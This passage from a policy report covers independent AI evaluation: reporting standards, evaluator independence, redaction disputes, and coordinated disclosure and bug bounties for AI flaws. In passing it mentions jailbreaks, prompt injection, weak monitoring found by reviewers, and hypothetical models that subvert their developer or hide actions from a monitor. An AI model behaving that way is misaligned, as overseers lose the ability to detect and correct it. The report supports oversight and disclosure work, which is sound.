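| Tasks | Which evaluations it ran, and which of them are private | Enough detail to show what skills they test | Contents, languages, date of creation, public or private |
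| Effort and uncertainty | No specific item | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Confidence intervals |
| Grading | No specific item | Scoring method, and the effect of cheating or refusals on scores | Formula or code, the judge's prompt or human rubric, human checks |
| Access window | Yes, with its likely effect on the conclusions | No | No |
| Funding and conflicts | Yes | No | Relationship with the developer |
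| Control of the text | The evaluator, after the developer has marked confidential material | No rule | No rule |

### What published results leave out

Most published results fall far short of any column in that table. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks for a minimal set of details needed to repeat a test. These include the prompt template, the output length limit and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

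Few of these scores have had a second check, as 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Readers can't tell why without the settings.

These percentages probably overstate how much developers leave unpublished. Reuel and colleagues worked from a shared repository of results, so a setting that appears only in a PDF appendix could count as missing. Most of the results are also ordinary benchmark scores, which differ a lot from a risk assessment of an unreleased model.

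The proposed remedy is a record that software mostly assembles from existing sources, because evaluators rarely fill in long forms. Each score gets a path that shows exactly what it measures. For instance, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" becomes accuracy on the advanced portion of one 500-problem version of the benchmark, as reported by a particular testing firm. Researchers and policymakers see different views of the same record. Records can be partly filled, which makes adoption easier but also lets developers leave awkward fields blank.

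Other templates cover less of this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers' model reports describe chemical and biological tests, including how the results inform decisions. Reuel and colleagues compare STREAM and another template, Audit Cards, with their own, and class both as partial reporting frameworks that contain neither logs of individual runs nor benchmark descriptions. An evaluator who uses Evaluation Cards for the scores could still need another document to explain the conditions of the work.

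Government institutes haven't settled on a single template either. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, members of the international network agreed that templates help, but they and industry participants couldn't agree on how flexible one should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare, but it fits badly when one evaluator has run a question-and-answer test and another has spent three weeks attacking a monitoring system.

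### AEF-1, requirement by requirement

The AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work and what they report. The AI Evaluator Forum released it in 2025 at the forum's public launch in San Diego. Transluce's invitation to the launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. The standard is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports.

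An evaluator first needs enough access and resources to do the work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise the minimum as open-ended queries to the model, ideally with access to its internals, plus enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests and enough time to be thorough. SecureBio lists the versions it could test, and if its access was too limited to judge some aspect of a model's capability or safety, it says so in its public report.

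Under AEF-1's second requirement, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs, declines funding in other cases, and reports which it did. It never accepts money that depends on the results.

This is the weakest part of the standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist covers only whether staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered OpenAI among others, and one contributor had recently left OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show this. The rule against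 control also applies only to the developer under evaluation. A competitor could therefore control the evaluator without breaking the rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor owned.

The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers most of these cases, but a reader who sees a row of "No" answers may not look further. Adding a look-back period and a question about job offers would fix much of this with little effort.

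Analytic autonomy means that evaluators decide the scope and methods of their work and how to present the results. SecureBio sends its report to the developer before publication so the developer can flag confidential business information, but SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and wording. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to stop anyone taking its findings out of context. It issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

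AEF-1 then calls for transparent methods and results, which for SecureBio means the items in the table above. Under the final heading, sensitive information, SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and anything that could help someone cause biological harm. To decide what is hazardous, it uses BioTIER, a set of topics that models should refuse to discuss, or consults people in academia, civil society and government. Developers may not remove a result because it looks bad. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether that materially affects its conclusions.

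The forum names SecureBio, METR and Transluce as early adopters. METR applied AEF-1 to its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and Transluce used it in an evaluation of how models handle mental health. All three had speakers at the launch, so their adoption isn't yet evidence that the standard appeals to anyone outside the group that produced it. AEF-1 also gives evaluators no way to make a developer agree to its terms. Adan and colleagues note that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing.

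### Promises and contracts

In September 2026, evaluators seemed to have won the argument over who controls what they publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers dated 18 September, sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to a company's board. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and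 the loss of funding. Their access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Under the letter's terms, a company could ask for redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. The process would have a time limit so that the company couldn't block a report by reviewing it indefinitely. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed the letter by early October, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

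But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. In its September principles, OpenAI had also called for evaluators to disclose conflicts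 and control their findings, which fills some gaps in the May guidance.

The replies don't rule out substantial company control over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask for such clauses, but their effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". OpenAI's definition covers even the evaluator's own work product, and almost everything an embedded evaluator works with is confidential. Under such terms, a company can refuse consent to publish the important parts of a report, even if it has no right to edit the text.

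Anthropic's exception for new firms is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. The exception has some justification, because new firms are more likely to reveal something sensitive by accident, but a right to comment would be enough to address that risk. A right to approve gives Anthropic more control than that, over the firms with the least bargaining power and no public record of standing up to a developer.

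Companies have good reason to worry about know-how reaching rivals, especially when evaluators work inside for months. Reuters reported that the parties were discussing a ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once, and having employees watch them as they work. But engineers may be less frank with evaluators when a colleague is in the room. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence, or at least make the assessment less credible.

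Later agreements give evaluators more than the early negotiating positions did. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" on the public's behalf.

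Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI is more specific. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had argued for public assessments that verify or falsify a developer's particular safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use, and will publish two reports with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can check.

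Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps an employee's mistaken offhand remark from being published as fact, but a well-informed employee's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

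Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control earlier in the process. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, and it can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The objection is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's choice of models and data.

Evaluators may also hold back without anyone asking them to. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from future investigations influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Adan and colleagues found a similar dependence in twelve African evaluation projects, where teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model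 access never had more than partial independence.

### Trade secrets, hazards and embarrassment

When a developer asks an evaluator to cut text from a report, the right response depends on whether the developer is protecting a trade secret, preventing harm or avoiding embarrassment.

A passage can be treated as a trade secret if a competitor could use it. Details of a training method would qualify, but the fact that a model cheats on tests usually would not. The developer can best identify the secret, so it makes sense for the evaluator to show it the draft. Often they can remove the detail and keep the finding. For instance, the evaluator can report that a monitor missed a certain kind of action without describing how the developer built the monitor.

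An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm, such as a working jailbreak or the answers to a test on making pathogens. The evaluator or an outside expert may be a better judge of these hazards than the developer, because a company is tempted to call its own weaknesses dangerous. SecureBio's predefined list and outside consultation reduce that temptation. Once a company has fixed a vulnerability, there is less reason to keep the description secret, though other companies' models may still have the same flaw.

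All the better agreements bar a company from removing a finding because it is unflattering, and SecureBio, Apollo and the signatories of the open letter support this rule. It is much harder to enforce than to write, because a company can nearly always find another reason to remove the text. For example, a passage that shows poor monitoring will probably also contain details of the monitoring, which the company could say are confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments.

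### The evidence missing from METR's reviews

METR published two reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 that show how far disclosing redactions can help. In both cases, Anthropic or METR withheld important evidence from the public version, and readers learned of the omission.

The first appeared on 20 October and examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on non-public examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

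That last disclosure was valuable because even a careful reader of all the public evidence would otherwise have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Readers now know to lower their estimate of it, but not by how much, because the missing examples could show one bad week or a basic fault in the system.

The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers.

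That reason covers both trade secrets and information hazards. A technique that speeds up AI research would be very valuable to a competitor, and spreading it adds to the danger if rapid progress is dangerous. The subject was also awkward for Anthropic, because METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR did publish that criticism, so Anthropic did not suppress everything unflattering, but outsiders cannot tell whether each cut was necessary.

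SecureBio's version of the disclosure rule, under which an evaluator says whether redactions "materially affect" the conclusions, is ambiguous in a case like this. The redactions didn't change METR's estimate, so an evaluator could truthfully say no, even though readers lost most of their ability to check the estimate. Apollo's agreement is better because it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. A useful disclosure would say what the missing evidence is about, which way it points, how much the conclusion depends on it and why it was cut.

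Even with perfect disclosure, the public has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's interests matter more the more text is redacted. Bak-Coleman reports, from METR's disclosures, that one of the evaluators on the November review was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment was answered "No". This doesn't show that the talks influenced the estimate, but readers who can't examine the evidence have little else to judge it by.

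ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments or designated evaluators, and for the developer. An institute among the trusted bodies could read the full version of a review like METR's and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the cuts seem justified. Anthropic could still keep its methods from competitors, provided the institute could also keep them secret.

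### How much openness is safe?

ISED recommends that evaluators default to maximum transparency and withhold specific information only for specific reasons. It argues that other researchers need to know how a test worked to find mistakes in it, and that officials need to know that two models were tested in comparable ways before they can compare them.

The case for openness is strongest for the details that Reuel and colleagues found missing most often. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning a model's temperature setting, its output limit, the number of attempts, the length of the access window or the evaluator's sources of funding. Developers and evaluators could publish nearly all of this now without serious risk of misuse, which suggests that fear of misuse explains rather little of the current gap in reporting.

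Prompts and test questions can be dangerous to publish. A full account of a successful jailbreak would show readers how to use it, and a good test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon may contain correct answers about chemical weapons. ISED would send such material only to vetted recipients with a legitimate need. The public would get an account of how the evaluators built and validated the test, perhaps with harmless invented examples. Readers could then judge whether the method was sensible, but they couldn't check the quality of the questions.

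Harmless questions can also be worth hiding, because published tests end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers will score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Evaluators can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes a leaked file easier to detect, but this doesn't stop a developer from writing thousands of similar questions and training on those. ISED therefore thinks evaluators would need to hold back a large proportion of a test set to reduce the problem substantially, though how large is still debated.

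SecureBio keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no one, and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. For other private evaluations, it withholds the solutions from developers. It also publishes only summary statistics, so that a company can't work out which tasks to train for, but this prevents readers from comparing results question by question, which would give a narrower interval.

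A small holdout set is little use for detecting leaks. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 released questions and 70% on 50 held-back questions of the same difficulty. The 95% margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 14 points, so the evaluator couldn't rule out chance. With 400 held-back questions, the margin would be about 7 points, and the gap would be fairly convincing evidence of a leak. This supports ISED's view that holding back only a few questions isn't enough.

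Test questions can leak even if nobody publishes them, because an evaluator who queries a model on the developer's servers ordinarily sends the questions there. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two responses. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its AILuminate safety benchmark privately and keeps prompts in reserve so it can rotate them. Secure computation goes further by letting an evaluator run a test without revealing its contents. Google DeepMind researchers describe an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. For one confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute.

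## How can a researcher without a contract report a flaw?

A researcher without a contract is free to publish, but often doesn't know where to report a flaw and may lose their account for looking for one. Most proposed solutions borrow from coordinated disclosure, the software security practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. In AI, a flaw is any reproducible behaviour that causes or risks harm, so the term also covers failures that are not security bugs.

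### How coordinated disclosure works

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual steps in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Someone finds a flaw and sends the software's maker, the vendor, a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor then triages the report by checking that it is correct and deciding how urgent it is. Engineers prepare a fix or a workaround, and the finder can confirm that it works. Finally, the vendor and the finder publish an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy. Customers still have to install the fix, so some remain exposed after publication.

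The finder keeps the flaw secret at first because announcing it before a fix exists mostly helps attackers. The agreed publication date gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can bring in a coordinator, a third party that passes information between the finder and vendors.

Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top payment for a security flaw to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Google pays only researchers who give it time to fix the problem before they publish, but according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, it doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. Google's *Expanding Transparency*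 says the company will publish most reports submitted from December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Google can't always reproduce a flaw, even from a well-written report with a clear video. When an attempt fails, its staff can't tell whether they did something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour only happens about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer may also have changed the model since the researcher tested it, and users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using.

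Harm is also harder to agree on. Google left jailbreaks out of its first bounty for generative AI partly because they typically affect only the session of the person who typed them, which makes it hard to say who was hurt. Jailbreaks may also be impossible to fix completely, because a model may have an unlimited number of them and blocking one can leave a close variant working. Close variants complicate payment too, because bounties go to the first reporter and it is often unclear whether two jailbreaks are the same.

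Still, a large class of AI flaws does fit the old process. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to act, similar to the rate for its bounties in general. (This says little about jailbreaks, which Google had excluded.)

The hardest problem is probably that one flaw can affect several developers' models. A flaw in a shared software component can also affect many products, but vendors can often look up which products contain that component. When several models have learned the same behaviour separately, somebody has to test each model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, so the researcher has to notify every affected company.

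### The safe-harbour proposal of March 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere towards researchers who look for flaws. Most of these companies' terms of service prohibited the jailbreaks and other attacks on safeguards that much safety research depends on. The review identified account suspensions during public-interest research at four of the seven companies. Without warning or justification, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its AI-generated images plagiarised existing work. The review found evidence of an appeals process at only three companies.

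Several developers already offered a safe harbour, but it mostly covered traditional security research, such as testing for unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The paper proposed two promises. In the legal one, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The developer treats their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and makes no claim under the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

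A company can't waive criminal law. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a tester who gets a model to produce illegal images could still face prosecution in some countries.

The technical promise is that the developer will make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, hear appeals, and reinstate anyone it suspended wrongly. This may matter more from day to day, because researchers who lose their accounts can't do any other work that depends on them. In return, researchers must avoid harming users, stop if they come across other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

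Longpre and colleagues say the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. This is their reply to the objection that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify, so the promise would give bad actors no extra cover.

This answer works well for lawsuits, since a company sues after the event with evidence in hand, but less well for account suspensions. A developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the prompts are still arriving, and a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that developers offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review. However, vetting favours people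 with the right affiliations, and an appeal leaves the researcher locked out until someone decides it. A developer could reasonably use both, but neither would fully protect an unknown, unaffiliated researcher.

### What developers and governments offer now

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading a draft, and Anthropic later started a bounty for jailbreaks. But in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and urged lawmakers to require safe harbours if companies would not adopt them.

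In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers whom third parties sue. The announcement includes no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open. The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone who tests a shop's chatbot may have a promise from the shop but none from the developer of the underlying model.

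Governments offer researchers places to report flaws, but much less protection. CERT/CC accepts reports of vulnerabilities in any company's systems, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts reports of security incidents in them. The European Union requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process, and its AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems. These requirements apply to companies and don't give outsiders permission to test anything.

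Developers now offer more and larger bounties, but each covers a narrow range of flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety flaws, and in July it turned an earlier biology bounty into an ongoing private programme. The table compares these with Anthropic's programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and Google's, described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where an AI system will read it, to change what the system does.

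| Programme | Open to | Rewards | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Public | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, content violations with no demonstrated safety impact |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge, $50,000 | Other flaws |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threat information, up to $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks; security flaws, which have their own channel |
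| Google, AI products | Public | Attacks that change a victim's data, leak private information or steal model parameters, up to $20,000 | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such |

Companies mostly pay nothing for reports of biased answers, bad advice or ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception if a flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition makes sense for a company that wants to pay for things it can repair, but it excludes many of the flaws that are hardest to repair. Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback functions in its products. But a feedback button is a poor substitute for coordinated disclosure if the researcher gets no reply and no publication date.

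The two biology programmes do pay for jailbreaks, but participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids them to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed. There is a strong case for secrecy about anything that could help someone make a biological weapon. But signing makes participants contracted testers, and they can no longer press the developer to act by setting a publication date.

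### A worked report

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot sometimes recommends an adult dose of a common medicine for a small child, even though the user has given the child's age. This example shows what a developer needs to know.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Assistant X, version 4.1, paid web app, used from Ireland on 3 November 2026 |
| Conditions | New conversation each time, default settings, web search off; the age comes in the first message and the question about the dose several messages later |
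| Frequency | Adult dose in 12 of 50 trials; in 0 of 50 when the age and the question are in the same message |
| Harm | A parent could give a child an overdose; no known case so far |
| Who else may be affected | A second developer's model made the same mistake in 5 of 50 trials; pharmacy apps built on Assistant X are untested |
| Evidence | All 100 conversations with Assistant X, including the correct answers, and the rule for judging a dose wrong |
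| Publication | Not yet public; the pharmacist plans to publish after an agreed date |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, because the same model may run in many products and under different local laws. Most of the 12 reporting systems in their survey ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only two ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

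In the example, the rate is 12/50, or 24%. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval, the Wilson method, uses the observed rate p, the number of trials n and z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.24 and n = 50, this gives 0.259 ± 0.116, or about 14% to 37%.

A screenshot shows only that the wrong answer appeared once. The model might make the mistake nearly every time or once in a million conversations, and the pharmacist might have discarded hundreds of correct answers before taking the picture. The 50 trials put the rate between about one in seven and three in eight.

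The developer can also use these figures to decide how many times to try to reproduce the flaw. At a rate of 24%, someone who tries five times has a 25% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 11 tries, or 20 if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval. The comparison with 0 of 50 suggests that the model is losing track of the age during the conversation, which gives engineers a possible cause to investigate first. After a fix, 50 clean runs would show that the rate is probably below 6%, but a single clean run would be very weak evidence because the unfixed model passes 76% of the time.

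The interval assumes that the trials are independent and that the pharmacist fixed their number in advance. It also applies only to this test, so the pharmacist can't conclude that 24% of parents who ask about medicine get a dangerous answer.

OpenAI's bounty rules require a prompt injection against someone else's agent to work at least 50% of the time, which can exclude dangerous attacks. An attack that succeeded in 12 of 50 trials would fail this test, since the whole interval is below 50%, yet an attacker who reached 1,000 users could expect to hijack about 240 of their agents. The threshold saves staff time, but a lower one combined with a required number of trials would probably catch more dangerous flaws with little extra work.

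### Who should receive a shared flaw?

The pharmacist should tell both developers whose models made the mistake. The makers of pharmacy apps also need to know, since they could add a warning or a dose check without waiting for a new model. (An employee of one of these companies would be in a different position, because of duties to the employer.)

Reporting a flaw to several companies by hand is tedious. The forms in the survey by Longpre and colleagues have between 7 and 53 fields and use different categories, so filling in one company's form rarely helps with another's. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. FLARE-AI, the open-source tool they built after consulting 49 experts, produces a single report that software can read, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether it could be used maliciously,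 and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a related system in which disclosure centres tag reports and recipients subscribe to the tags they need. For example, Meta could follow reports about a particular Llama model, and a government agency could follow those about cybersecurity. In both schemes, a developer would learn of a relevant flaw without relying on a rival to pass it on.

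FLARE-AI seems a clear improvement on filling in a dozen forms. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form, but nobody has measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Sending a report to everyone can also be a mistake. CERT/CC warns that a secret is more likely to leak the more parties know it and the longer they keep it. This hardly matters for the wrong dose, since no attacker is waiting to use it. But a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on many models would do better to tell the most exposed developers first, or to hand the case to a coordinator. A coordinator also reduces the number of conversations from 15 to six when a researcher and five developers would otherwise all deal with each other directly.

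### How long to wait

The traditional 90-day disclosure deadline for software bugs is getting shorter. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish the serious bugs it reports to other organisations after 30 days and the rest after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). If nobody answers, it will aim to call in a coordinator after 15 days. The deadline stays at seven days for bugs that attackers are already using. Anthropic will negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

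Its reasoning is that AI helps people write fixes faster but also makes it more likely that someone else will find the same bug. If there is a 1% chance each day that another person finds it, the chance of rediscovery is about 26% over 30 days and 60% over 90. However, Anthropic still has serious reports that are unpublished after the old 90-day limit, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days.

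The new deadlines apply to software bugs, and Anthropic's own jailbreak bounty has no publication deadline. This difference is partly justified, because a working jailbreak for biological information can be dangerous for as long as any model is vulnerable to it. But a developer that expects volunteer maintainers to fix serious bugs in 30 days could at least agree to a date for publishing the type of jailbreak, how often it worked and whether it still works, while keeping the method secret.

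How long a researcher should wait before publishing a flaw in a model depends mainly on whether publication would help an attacker. If it would, 30 to 90 days is a sensible starting point, with an extension if the developer shows real progress. For the wrong dose, a few days should be enough for the developer to confirm the error and add a warning. Parents can protect themselves by checking with a pharmacist as soon as they know about the error, so a long silence would mainly protect the developer's reputation. When a flaw has no complete fix, the researcher shouldn't agree to wait for one, because it might never come.

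### Too many reports

AI has also made reports much easier to write. Google now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the figure for the previous December (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). AI also finds real vulnerabilities, so staff have to read the reports to tell the good ones from the bad.

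HackenProof says AI now triages 70% of its submissions without human help. HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, requires researchers to verify their identity, and lets customers limit how many reports they receive. The team behind the blockchain software Firedancer makes researchers destroy one SOL, a cryptocurrency token, for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if the report turns out to be a duplicate.

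A fee would probably deter spam, but it would also deter the pharmacist, who has one flaw to report and expects no reward. Identity checks burden honest reporters less, but they rule out anonymity, which some researchers need if they fear losing their accounts. A volume limit is riskier still if it accepts reports in order of arrival, because a serious report may arrive after the limit is reached.

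For AI flaws, it would be better to ask for evidence that is easy to check. If a report gives the number of trials, the conditions and the full conversations, a developer's software can rerun the test before anyone reads the text. An AI system can invent a result such as "12 of 50" as easily as it can write a long report, but 20 repeat runs would probably expose the invention. Honest reporters can also use AI to run the trials, and their AI-written reports may then be better than a human's screenshot. OpenAI's new security bonuses partly encourage this kind of evidence, because they reward high-quality reports and the company particularly values a reliable demonstration of the bug.

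Developers should also count duplicates before closing them. When two people independently report the same flaw, they show that others can find it, which is a reason to fix it sooner and shorten the wait before publication. Duplicates from people using the same AI tool are weaker evidence of independent discovery, but an attacker can use that tool too.

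## Who can raise an alarm when findings are confidential?

A researcher without a contract can give a developer a deadline and then publish the findings. Contracted evaluators and employees usually can't, because they have promised confidentiality in return for access or a job. Yet they are more likely to come across something serious, such as an unreleased model that hides its actions from a monitor. If the developer ignores their warning, they have to find someone else who is allowed to hear it and able to act on it.

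### Who could act on a warning?

| Recipient | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | Question executives, delay a release, widen an evaluator's access | Shares the company's interests and may tell nobody |
| A regulator or attorney general | Investigate and seek penalties | Can act only within its legal powers |
| A government institute | Test the model itself and brief other agencies | Often depends on the developer's cooperation |
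| Another evaluator | Check the finding and repeat the test | Can't compel anyone, and may have signed its own confidentiality agreement |
| The press | Tell the public and make officials respond | May be unable to check a technical claim, and the source risks a dismissal or lawsuit |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that began in December 2026. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models looks dangerous, the committee may be the only body outside OpenAI's staff to receive the findings, and Transluce doesn't say what the committee must do in that case.

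A government institute can check an evaluator's warning only if it has access to the model. The UK's AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements. In September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. An evaluator could have warned AISI about that model, but AISI couldn't have repeated the test.

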